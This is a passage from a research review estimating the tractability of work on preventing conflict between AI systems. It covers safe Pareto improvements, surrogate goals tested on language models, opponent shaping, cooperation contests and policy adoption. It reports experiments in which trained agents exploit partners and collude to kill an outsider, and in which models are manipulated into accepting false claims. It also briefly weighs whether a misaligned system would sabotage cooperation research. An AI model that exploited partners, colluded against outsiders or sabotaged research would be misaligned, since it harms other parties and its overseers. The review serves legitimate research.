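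CLR, where all three authors worked, has doubts about the other assumptions. Its unpublished work suggests that the argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitments, though CLR hasn't finished checking this. The assumption that nobody will punish renegotiation is less secure, because a rival might look only at whether you use SPIs and bargain harder if you do. CLR also thinks the algorithm behind the main theorem needs reworking, because it offers the fallback to anyone who runs the same kind of program, however aggressively they bargain. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, but CLR hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

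### Disclosing secrets conditionally

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) deals with private information, which the work on renegotiation assumes is absent. In the paper's approach, a program reveals a secret only if the other side's program has committed to using the information in an acceptable way.

An invented example shows why the condition matters. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. The first country is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only it knows which. War is worth 70 to it if it is strong and 30 if it is weak. If the second country offers 70, the first will always accept, and the second will keep 30. If the second offers 30, a weak rival will accept, leaving the second country 70, but a strong one will fight, leaving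 the second country 10 on average. Offering 30 therefore gives the second country an average of 40, which is better than a certain 30, so it makes that offer and there is a war half the time.

A strong country could prevent the war by revealing its military plans, but suppose doing so cuts its chance of winning to 60%. War would then be worth only 50 to it, and its rival could offer 50. The strong country keeps its secret and fights. With conditional disclosure, it shows its plans only to a program that has already promised to give it 80 in return for proof of strength. It gets 80 instead of 70, and its rival gets 20 instead of 10. If war is worth $w$ to the strong country and $v$ to its rival, any promised payment $x$ will do as long as

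$$w \le x \le 100 - v$$

In this case that means any payment between 70 and 90.

Unlike surrogate goals and SPIs, conditional disclosure removes one of the causes of conflict. But a country must be able to prove the secret it discloses, and resolve is much harder to prove than the number of missiles. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical. That could be a serious problem for conditional disclosure, since the code might contain the secret it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and colleagues think conditional disclosure could be combined with SPIs, but they left that work for later.

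### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly extended SPIs to more situations. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) generalises the idea to choices between games, such as whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or each receive $5. It also suggests using SPIs to compare the rules an institution might set. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) constructs SPIs from commitments that others can verify after the game. This could matter a lot for AI, because it is usually easier to find out what a system did than to predict from its code what it will do.

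In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players choose symbolic moves, called tokens, after agreeing what each combination of tokens will make them do. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already shown that tokens let a computer find SPIs in polynomial time. Without tokens, the search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game.

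The new paper also allows players to destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or trade with an outsider. Consider a game of Chicken where each driver gets −9 in a crash, a lone darer gets 5 while the other driver gets 1, and both get 3 if they swerve. The payoffs total −18 in a crash and 6 in every other outcome. The drivers agree that if their tokens indicate a crash, they will choose one of the safe outcomes and give the 24 they saved to whoever holds a certain security. Each is then as badly off as in a crash, so neither has a reason to bargain differently. But they sell the security beforehand and split the proceeds. If an investor expects each driver to dare one time in six, a crash has a 1-in-36 chance and the security is worth ⅔. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the maximum possible.

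Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this works in nearly any game where the players' total payoff can vary, provided the investor thinks every outcome that sensible players might reach is possible. The result also requires that the players can transfer payoff freely and that the investor cannot influence them. Neither condition is likely to hold in a war between great powers, because no country could pay out the equivalent of its own destruction, and anyone holding a security that pays when negotiations fail would have a reason to sabotage them.

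The paper also measures how often different kinds of SPI exist in 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Tokens combined with payments did especially well, making SPIs more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, because payments create more ways to divide the gains. The frequencies are hard to apply to AI conflict because the payoffs in real disputes are not random.

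### Lock-out and backfire

Agents will not necessarily use an SPI just because one exists. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could rule out SPIs by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. Timing could also be a problem, since surrogate goals may only work if an agent adopts them before making any other commitments about bargaining.

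Promoting SPIs could even make conflict worse. People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and an AI system that expects its conflicts to be mild might make higher demands. In the desert game, the commissions might hear about the plan and start demanding the desert half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Their demands would then clash one time in four instead of one in 16. If the plan failed in more than a quarter of those clashes, perhaps because one side never really disarmed, there would be more wars than without the plan.

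To avoid this, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is considering two conditions on an agent's demands. Participation independence requires them to be the same whether or not the other side joins the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if the agent had known all along that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% had it known its rival would refuse, meets the first condition but violates the second. Its rival then faces a higher demand because of an SPI it never joined. CLR hasn't settled whether rivals would insist on foreknowledge independence. Meeting that condition would probably require more careful planning during AI development.

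Oesterheld himself has also pointed out a gap in the theory. An SPI is better for everyone than some default way of bargaining, but it may not be better than every alternative to that default. Aliceland's government might agree that an unarmed quarrel is better than a war and still prefer to bind itself to an ultimatum. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly close the gap, because their method can improve on whatever programs the parties would otherwise have chosen, including ultimatums.

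These problems seem to have made CLR more cautious. Its 2025 review mentions work on when promoting SPIs might undermine them, and CLR plans to study how to tell when promoting them is safe. The agenda also focuses on narrow failures of reasoning, because a broad attempt to change how AI systems bargain might delay commitments that would have supported SPIs.

### Would capable AI systems work this out themselves?

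The objection that capable AI systems might avoid wasteful wars anyway is especially strong against research on SPIs. A system that can direct a war can presumably understand a 14-page paper on how to avoid one. It also has good reason to look for such methods, since using an SPI wouldn't weaken its bargaining position. The Center on Long-Term Risk largely accepts this. It thinks AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but that this isn't certain enough to make further work pointless.

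Suppose SPIs could prevent half the harm from AI conflict if everyone used them, and that AI systems would use them without any research or advocacy in 80% of the cases where they would help. Research and advocacy could then prevent at most 10% of the harm (half of the remaining 20%). If AI systems would use them without that work in 95% of cases, the limit would be 2.5%. The remaining cases may also be the hardest to fix, since they would involve unusually hasty or confused systems.

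The argument counts more against conflict research than against alignment research. Even a misaligned system has a reason to avoid wasting resources on a war, but it has none to correct its own goals. For the same reason, people could be less suspicious of AI help with SPIs. CLR thinks a misaligned system has no clear motive to sabotage research designed to benefit every party.

The best reply is still that AI systems may make commitments too early. Suppose two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something, but neither can quickly verify what the other has done. Both could commit before discovering that their demands add up to 120%. They might commit even if they saw the danger, because promising to back down if the demands clash would invite the other side to ask for more. People or weaker systems could also commit a stronger system to a policy it would never have chosen.

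A system that is good at most things may also not be good at this kind of reasoning. The Center on Long-Term Risk says current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given plenty of background material, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. Models may get better quickly. But a system may not correct its views on decision theory as it becomes more capable, because it would use those same views to judge whether they needed correcting.

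The argument is a good reason to lower $k_C$, the tractability of conflict research, but not to set it to zero. It is also a reason to prioritise preventing early mistakes over designing ever better SPIs, since future systems could design those themselves.

### Progress per researcher-year

In ten years, work on SPIs has gone from an unpublished idea to about half a dozen formal papers, including the one on conditional disclosure. If two to five people worked on this theory at any one time, which is a guess, it took 20 to 50 researcher-years, or roughly three to eight per formal paper. That is a respectable rate for theoretical research, and individuals and very small teams did almost all of the work, so the field doesn't seem too small to produce theory.

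The number of papers is a poor measure of how much of the problem is solved, though. A proof that SPIs exist in more kinds of games counts as a paper even if none of those games resembles a dispute between AI systems. Some of the most important work is missing from that count because CLR hasn't published it. If CLR's finding about simultaneous commitments holds up, it could matter more than several extensions of the basic theory.

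Counting the unrealistic assumptions that researchers have removed would be more informative. The 2024 paper showed that SPIs can appeal to parties who have their own beliefs about who would win, and the 2025 work on verifying commitments afterwards may reduce the need to read a rival's code. But no published theorem covers SPIs between parties who have private information and commit at different times, which is the most likely situation for real AI systems. A proof for that case would be stronger evidence of tractability than ten more papers about games in which no one has private information and everyone moves at the same time.

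## Judging tractability from experiments

Researchers can train language models to bargain more cooperatively in simple games, and in one experiment the improvement held up against opponents trained to exploit it. They can also get a model to respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one, which is what a surrogate goal requires. These results justify only a slightly higher estimate of tractability, because they all come from games and short written scenarios that have little in common with a war.

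An experiment can measure how often AI systems cooperate or fight, test a remedy, or check that a remedy still works with unfamiliar partners or higher stakes. Measurement alone is weak evidence of tractability. If two models reach a deal in 60% of negotiations, there is room for improvement, but the result doesn't show how to achieve it. A remedy that raises the figure to 90% shows that work on the problem can produce results. But models that practised only with copies of themselves may have learned a habit that fails with unfamiliar partners.

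Many experiments with language models only measure how the models behave. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Against 240 classical strategies, the models did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. But this is the most famous game in game theory, and the models were probably trained on text about it.

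Results can also change from one model to the next. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively in economic games, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its own payoff. Measurement is still necessary, because nobody can tell whether a remedy works without a good test. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) treated measurement as a first step towards shaping how models behave.

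### Opponent shaping

Two programs that learn by trial and error usually end up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), each program gets −1 points per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting earns 1 more point whatever the opponent does, so a program that treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment learns to defect.

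Jakob Foerster and his co-authors made the agent take its opponent's learning into account. Their method, LOLA, adjusts the first agent's parameters $\theta^1$ to reduce

$$L^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big)$$

$L^1$ and $L^2$ are the agents' losses, which are low when the agents do well, and $\eta$ is the size of the opponent's learning steps. The second term in the brackets is the opponent after one step of learning from the first agent's behaviour. An agent that defects teaches its opponent to defect, and LOLA takes the resulting loss into account. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, so self-interested agents reached the best joint outcome. Foerster and his co-authors also ran a round-robin tournament against other learning algorithms, which was an early test with unfamiliar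 partners but covered only this game and one other.

LOLA requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, and it predicts only one step ahead. The computation it needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Later methods avoid these problems by letting an agent observe how its opponent changes over several games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In each trial, the agents play five episodes of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner updates after every episode, while the "shaper" updates only after all five, so training rewards the shaper for changing the other agent's behaviour over time.

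| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled for hares in 90% of runs, but the shaper reliably got its partner to hunt the stag. In the other two games, the shaper exploited its partner. The combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma still rose from 2.00 to 4.06, so reporting only the total would have made the exploitation look like successful cooperation.

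In Chicken, the shaper quickly learned to swerve less often and forced its opponent to give way, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel. Garcia Segura and colleagues always paired a shaper with an ordinary learner, but two shapers might both refuse to swerve, which would be a commitment race. To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to change the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. Opponent shaping therefore gives an agent influence over others without making it less likely to start a conflict. The tests also used one small model and games with two moves and no conversation, so they are poor evidence about negotiations between governments.

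### Contests with unfamiliar partners

The 2023 Melting Pot contest was designed to test whether trained agents would cooperate with agents they had never met. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams trained agents for four game worlds with 7 to 16 players, which called for skills such as sharing resources, returning favours and punishing cheats. The organisers then placed these agents among unfamiliar ones, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. More than 100 teams took part, 73 submitted agents in the first phase, and 23 reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios the teams hadn't been able to study in advance. Eight of the 23 beat the best previous method.

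This is weaker evidence that cooperation can generalise than it looks, because the highest-scoring entry was a set of hand-written rules, including a way to tell teammates from strangers. Scores depended only on how well a team's own agents did, and high-scoring teams often left the strangers badly off. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. Conflict researchers want to prevent groups from cooperating internally to attack outsiders.

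Of the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues profiled in detail, the winner also did worst in the prisoner's dilemma world. It did very well in a few worlds and badly in the others. The researchers concluded that ranking the teams separately in each world, and using more than one measure of everyone's welfare, would have discouraged such strategies.

The organisers' next contest, in 2024, used language models in Google DeepMind's Concordia simulator. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 25 teams. In four of the settings, the agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, and competed in a reality show made up of small games. In the fifth, which was the closest to war, two villages had to negotiate an alliance against raiders. Every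 team used the same nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and wrote the surrounding code that gave it a memory, did calculations or structured its prompts.

Agents averaged just 0.426 on a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum, and only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used as a baseline. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, which an agent can also use to talk others into a bad deal.

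Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final, so some of the apparent progress was probably overfitting, which only the held-out scenarios revealed. Smith and colleagues also found that the model sometimes failed to produce anything relevant. The model was small even by 2024 standards, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The drop between practice and final scores is more informative, because testing on familiar scenarios is no more trustworthy with a bigger model.

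### Sharing a resource

GovSim, another simulation, tests whether language models can avoid using up a shared resource. Suppose a lake contains 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of the month doubles by the next. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, but if they keep taking more, the fish run out. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), only the most powerful models sustained the resource, and even the best did so less than 54% of the time. Communication between the agents was essential.

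The researchers also tried a remedy, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes in detail. They reminded each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The original researchers claimed that this fixed the agents' failure to foresee the consequences of their actions. But the reminder gives each agent the sustainable amount, so it may help with arithmetic more than with any conflict of interest. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same figure and telling them that a rival intends to ignore it.

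All five agents in a simulation run on the same model, so they may agree because they reason alike. Governments using AI systems from different developers could not rely on that similarity. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites later work that tried to prevent collapse in other ways, through elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. These methods are closer to how people manage fisheries, but they need an authority or a record that everyone accepts, and countries close to war often have neither.

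### Training models to resist exploitation

The most encouraging experiment on bargaining is in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). In the main game, two agents repeatedly divide coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they are honest about their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

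Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model learns to increase its own reward, made the agents greedy. They told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. The same thing happened in two other games and with models from several families, some of which had been more cooperative before training. Developers could therefore make their systems worse at bargaining by accident, using methods they already rely on.

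The remedy, Advantage Alignment, is a descendant of LOLA. In ordinary training, an agent learns from its advantage $A^1_t$, which is how much better its action at time $t$ turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, $\gamma$ gives more weight to recent rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. If the first agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and the agent learns to help the other agent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and it learns to hurt the other agent. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the new term, and every agent trained this way became greedy.

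| Training in the coin game | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for both agents' payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The middle row shows why success with copies isn't enough. Models rewarded for the joint payoff did almost perfectly together, but greedy agents exploited them. Models trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint gains but were much harder to exploit.

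Piche and colleagues then froze these models and trained new opponents to gain as much as possible from them. The opponents learned to cooperate. When the researchers did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, the opponents learned to exploit it. Some insisted that scissors beat rock, and the model accepted this. An opponent trained to find weaknesses is about the most demanding unfamiliar partner a model could face, so this result should count for more than games between copies.

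Advantage Alignment wasn't entirely reliable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. The agents' behaviour could also change with the required answer format. Simply prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, which is the pattern we would expect from a false success in a familiar game. Advantage Alignment also uses both agents' rewards during training. This doesn't rule out using the method, because a developer could train a system against its own copies and would no longer need the reward information once the system was in use.

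It is much less clear whether the method would help in a war. Reciprocity works in the coin game because there is always another round, and a player loses only a few coins by punishing a greedy partner. Punishment can't change a rival's behavior if the war destroys both countries. Retaliation is also dangerous when information is poor, because a tit-for-tat player that mistakes an accident for an attack will hit back, and the other side will then retaliate. The method might help more in trade disputes or minor military incidents than in the most destructive conflicts.

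### Surrogate goals in language models

The first public account of surrogate goals appeared in December 2017, but the first experiment on them seems to date from April 2026. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, each containing a harmful threat and a harmless one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned, so a model with this goal should give in to the two threats equally often.

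The researchers compared three main methods. One was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples, so that it answered the harmless threats as it had originally answered the harmful ones. The remaining method splits the job into three separate conversations:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
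2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding harmful threat.
3. In a new conversation, the model responds to the rewritten scenario.

In the last conversation, the model never learns that the threat was harmless, so it has no reason to resist more than usual. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The researchers also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the model's behaviour by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models.

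Models could have appeared to succeed without having a surrogate goal in two ways. Some never gave in to any threat, so they would have treated harmful and harmless threats identically. Others gave in to threats that made no sense, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues changed the prompts to make the models' responses to real threats more varied and to discourage them from giving in to pointless ones. These changes made the test meaningful, but the results depend partly on prompts written to produce this behavior.

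Small errors may matter more than they appear to. In the earlier example, Alice gives in to threats 70% of the time and Bob expects 5.5 from threatening to kill her. If she gave in to sphere threats only 67% of the time, Bob would expect about 5.1 from threatening the sphere, so he would go back to threatening to kill her. If she gave in 73% of the time, he would expect about 6.0 and would gain more from extortion than before. She could correct a three-percentage-point shortfall by choosing a sphere so that Bob loses 3.6 instead of 4.9 when he carries out the threat, but only if she knew how large the error was.

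Oesterheld and colleagues mention another possible correction, which is to make the agent less willing to give in to harmful threats. Bob would then have a clear reason to prefer harmless ones. But a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, would meet more resistance and carry out more of his harmful threats.

The main gap is that the scenarios are fixed texts with no real threatener, so the results can't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, switch to the harmless threat or exploit the translation step. The model can also only give in or refuse, and responses such as calling the police or recruiting an ally have no obvious harmless equivalent. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. A more capable model might translate threats more accurately, but it might also recognise a rewritten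 scenario.

### Spite

As of October 2026, CLR doesn't appear to have published its study of whether training on constant-sum games makes a model spiteful, so the study shouldn't be counted as evidence either way. The coin game results can't replace that study, because the greedy agents took coins that were worth something to them instead of giving up reward to hurt the other agent.

A simple test would have the trained model choose between an outcome where it and a stranger each get 5 and one where it gets 4 and the stranger gets nothing. Choosing the second might indicate spite, or the model might be treating the choice as another contest in which only the difference matters. The evidence for spite would be more convincing if the result held in settings that looked nothing like the training games, and if a model trained on games with shared gains didn't behave the same way. Emergent misalignment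 makes the hypothesis plausible because it shows that narrow training can have broad effects.

Researchers would need to reduce spite as well as find it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* also proposes changes to training that would discourage it. However, an AI system may need to punish others to deter them, so removing every inclination to punish could make it easy to exploit. The value of the work also depends on whether goals that a system picks up early in training last, because an early correction achieves little if later training overwrites them.

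Some evidence suggests that training text can change how models treat others. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on mixtures of ordinary web text and documents describing antisocial people, then had them send money in a game. With 1% antisocial text, the models endorsed the corresponding beliefs 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. They sent an average of $4.38 or $5.41, depending on which of two sets of antisocial documents they were trained on. With only antisocial text, the averages were $3.51 and $4.88.

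The two sets of documents changed the model's beliefs equally at the 1% level but led to different behaviour. A remedy that made a model express kinder views might therefore improve its bargaining less than its answers suggest. Sending less money is also closer to distrust than to spite, and distrust could be a sensible response to what the model has read.

### The next experiment

These experiments need few resources. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained all their models on a single graphics processor. Oesterheld and colleagues had two people build and run the surrogate-goal tests, with free or subsidised access to the models. It took more than eight years for anyone to publish an experiment on one of the field's best-known ideas, even though language models had made such an experiment fairly easy for part of that time. This suggests an extra researcher could still find useful work that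 nobody else is doing.

Most of the evidence, however, comes from outside the narrow definition of the field. The surrogate-goal experiment tests the only remedy here that clearly fits that definition, while GovSim, the two contests and the work on exploitation are about cooperation more generally. An estimate that uses the narrow headcount should therefore treat the other results as incidental help from outside the field, which lowers the estimated tractability of the remaining work. Crediting those results to the 15 researchers in the narrow count would make the field look smaller and more productive than it is.

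A good next experiment would combine the two most useful designs. Researchers could give a current model a surrogate goal, freeze it, and train a threatener, free to make harmful or harmless threats, to extract as much as possible from it. The surrogate goal would pass if the threatener settled on harmless threats and extracted no more than it could from an unmodified model. If it also passed with models from several developers, in disputes unlike the training scenarios, and with the described losses raised from dollars to lives, that would be a reason to raise $k_C$ considerably. If the threatener went back to harmful threats, researchers would discover the failure before anyone relied on the method.

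## Checking whether results are adopted and whether the field can use more money

Estimating tractability also requires checking whether findings change how people build or govern AI, and whether extra money leads to more good work. A theorem about bargaining won't prevent wars if nobody who builds or regulates AI uses it, and a donation won't produce research if the charity that receives it can't find a project to fund.

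Both work as discounts on $k$. Suppose $k$ measures how much of the problem a proportional increase in good research would solve if people used the results. Let $a$ be the chance that they use them, and let $e$ be the percentage increase in good research that comes from 1% more money. For a donor, tractability is then

$$k_{\text{donor}} = a\,e\,k$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $a$ is 0.3 and $e$ is 0.5 for conflict research. The donor should then use 0.15$k$ instead of $k$. Alignment's $k$ needs the same adjustment. If its values are 0.6 and 0.8, the multiplier is 0.48, so the ratio $k_C/k_A$ falls to about a third of its original value, which would erase a threefold advantage for conflict research. A researcher who is ready to lead a project can ignore $e$, because their own work is the extra work, so with the same numbers the ratio only halves.

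### The EU Code of Practice

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has tried to get multi-agent risks into the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code companies can use to comply with the AI Act. It joined the consultation in 2024, presented a short version of the draft that became Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy, and took part in working groups on classifying and mitigating risks. According to CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, later drafts of the Code included most of the additions CAIF proposed to the list of risks.

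CAIF itself reported this influence. Its claim may well be accurate, since people in the working groups could see which suggestions the drafters took up. But CAIF's accounts don't quote the wording or identify the drafts, and *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) claimed only that CAIF had argued for including multi-agent risks.

Influence that is visible in a document would be better evidence. Showing it requires a draft without the idea, a dated submission proposing it, and a later draft that includes it in recognisable words. The first draft of the Code of Practice came out on 14 November 2024 and already drew on a public consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Nearly 1,000 stakeholders were then due to discuss it with the chairs, as the law firm DLA Piper's *EU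 AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) explains, so somebody else could have made the same suggestion. The taxonomy's division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion would be the easiest idea to trace, since other participants were unlikely to choose the same three categories independently.

The final Code appeared in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Conflict between AI systems is not one of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises the process that companies must follow to identify other systemic risks. Companies must also consider sources of risk such as a model's capabilities and propensities, and a tendency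 to enter into conflict with other AI systems is one such propensity. A company can therefore treat conflict as a possible cause of harm or add it to its own list of risks, but the Code doesn't specify it as a risk in the way it does cyber offence.

This difference could matter. In the invented war over territory, each AI system did what its government wanted, so there was no loss of control. A company could test a model thoroughly for all four specified risks without having it negotiate with a rival.

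A small change to the Code could still have a large effect. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they expected these obligations to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, the developers of the most advanced models. Those are the companies that conflict researchers most want to influence. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so there should be another chance to change it by mid-2027.

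*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 paper from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of interacting agents and calls for tests that cover conflict and collusion. CAIF raises money for this work, so it has a reason to emphasise what is missing. But the paper's conclusion also counts against CAIF's own record in policy, which makes the conclusion more believable.

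Governments are taking up the wider subject of risks from multi-agent systems. For example, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers how to govern deployments of several agents. This overlap isn't evidence that CAIF prompted the interest, and managing a group of deployed agents is a very different problem from preventing a war.

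### Proposals to AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is at an earlier stage in trying to get AI companies to use safe Pareto improvements. In 2025, it started to draft policies that would make future AI systems more likely to use them when bargaining. It planned to turn the drafts into practical requests in 2026, with comments from other researchers and contacts at AI companies. No company had a finished proposal to accept or reject when CLR wrote its 2025 review, so the lack of adoption by then is poor evidence about whether companies would be willing. Some of the delay may also be deliberate, because CLR worries that promoting these methods badly could backfire.

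The possible benefit is considerably smaller if companies might not adopt the results. In the earlier example, research and advocacy could prevent at most 10% of the harm from AI conflict. If there is a one-in-four chance that a company adopts a proposal and keeps it through later training, the limit falls to 2.5%. If two rival developers both have to adopt and keep it, and they decide independently, the chance is one in 16 and the limit is about 0.6%. Their decisions probably wouldn't be independent, because one company's policy would make it easier to persuade the next, so the limit could be anywhere between 0.6% and 2.5%.

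CLR's work on personas is a useful comparison for safe Pareto improvements. Researchers at Anthropic tested inoculation prompting, so the evidence of interest doesn't come only from CLR. Some of Anthropic's work was concurrent with CLR's, which makes it less clear who influenced whom. Companies already have problems with reward hacking, so they had an immediate reason to try the technique. They will probably be slower to take an interest in safe Pareto improvements, which address disputes that mostly haven't happened yet.

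Anyone checking for adoption should look at AI companies' safety frameworks and at their system cards, which describe the tests run on each new model. These documents change often, so it is important to use the current versions. The five frameworks that the Future of Life Institute dated in its comparison all came out between April and September 2025. The strongest evidence of adoption would be a test in which a model bargains with another AI system or responds to its threats, and in which certain results would delay the model's release. A test with no consequences would be weaker evidence, and a general statement that multi-agent risks are important would be weaker still. Funding outside research, as Google DeepMind is doing through the $10m call, shows interest in the subject but comes well before using the results.

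### Three grants from 350 applications

CAIF's selection rounds are the best public evidence on whether the field can use more money. The figures come from its accounts and from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*:

| Round | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants, 2024 | over 350 | 3 funded for £657,000; 2 more, worth about £170,000, sent back for revision |
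| First PhD fellowship | 150 | 16 places |
| Second PhD fellowship | 240 | 14 places |

Fewer than 1% of grant applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had succeeded by the end of 2024, but a shortage of money doesn't seem to be the reason. According to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, CAIF had awarded less than half of its grant budget for the year.

One explanation is that there weren't enough good projects. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of the rest didn't fit CAIF's priorities. CAIF accepted three, one after a revision and two with conditions. It encouraged several rejected applicants to reapply, but none did. If this explanation is right, another donation to CAIF in 2024 would mostly have added to its reserves.

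The other explanation is that the process turned away work that CAIF could have funded. CAIF deliberately kept the scope broad and blamed itself for failing to explain what it wanted. Most applicants got feedback only after the decision, when it was too late to fix a flaw. CAIF hired contractors because its technical staff couldn't handle the volume. It also struggled to keep outside advisers consistently engaged, since grantmaking wasn't their main job. CAIF expected that it could fund significantly more proposals, without lowering its standards, if it discussed them with applicants before deciding.

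The 1% figure makes the filter look stricter than it was. If 80% of the 350 applications were out of scope and half of the rest didn't fit the priorities, 35 serious candidates would remain, and the five successes, including the two revisions, would be one in seven. The shortage of projects was also small. CAIF had at least £650,000 left to award, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gives its median grant as close to £150,000. About four more typical grants would have used the remaining money, so a slightly better process or a slightly more generous committee could have made a large difference.

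This is only weak evidence about research on catastrophic conflict. CAIF's 2024 accounts list three large university grants, which appear to be the ones from this round. They funded work at Michigan on measuring cooperation, at the University of Washington on how norms of cooperation emerge, and at Harvard on AI tools that help humanitarian negotiators. All three fall in the middle category but outside the narrow one. The round is therefore evidence of how much money cooperative AI could absorb, and $e$ could be higher or lower for conflict research alone.

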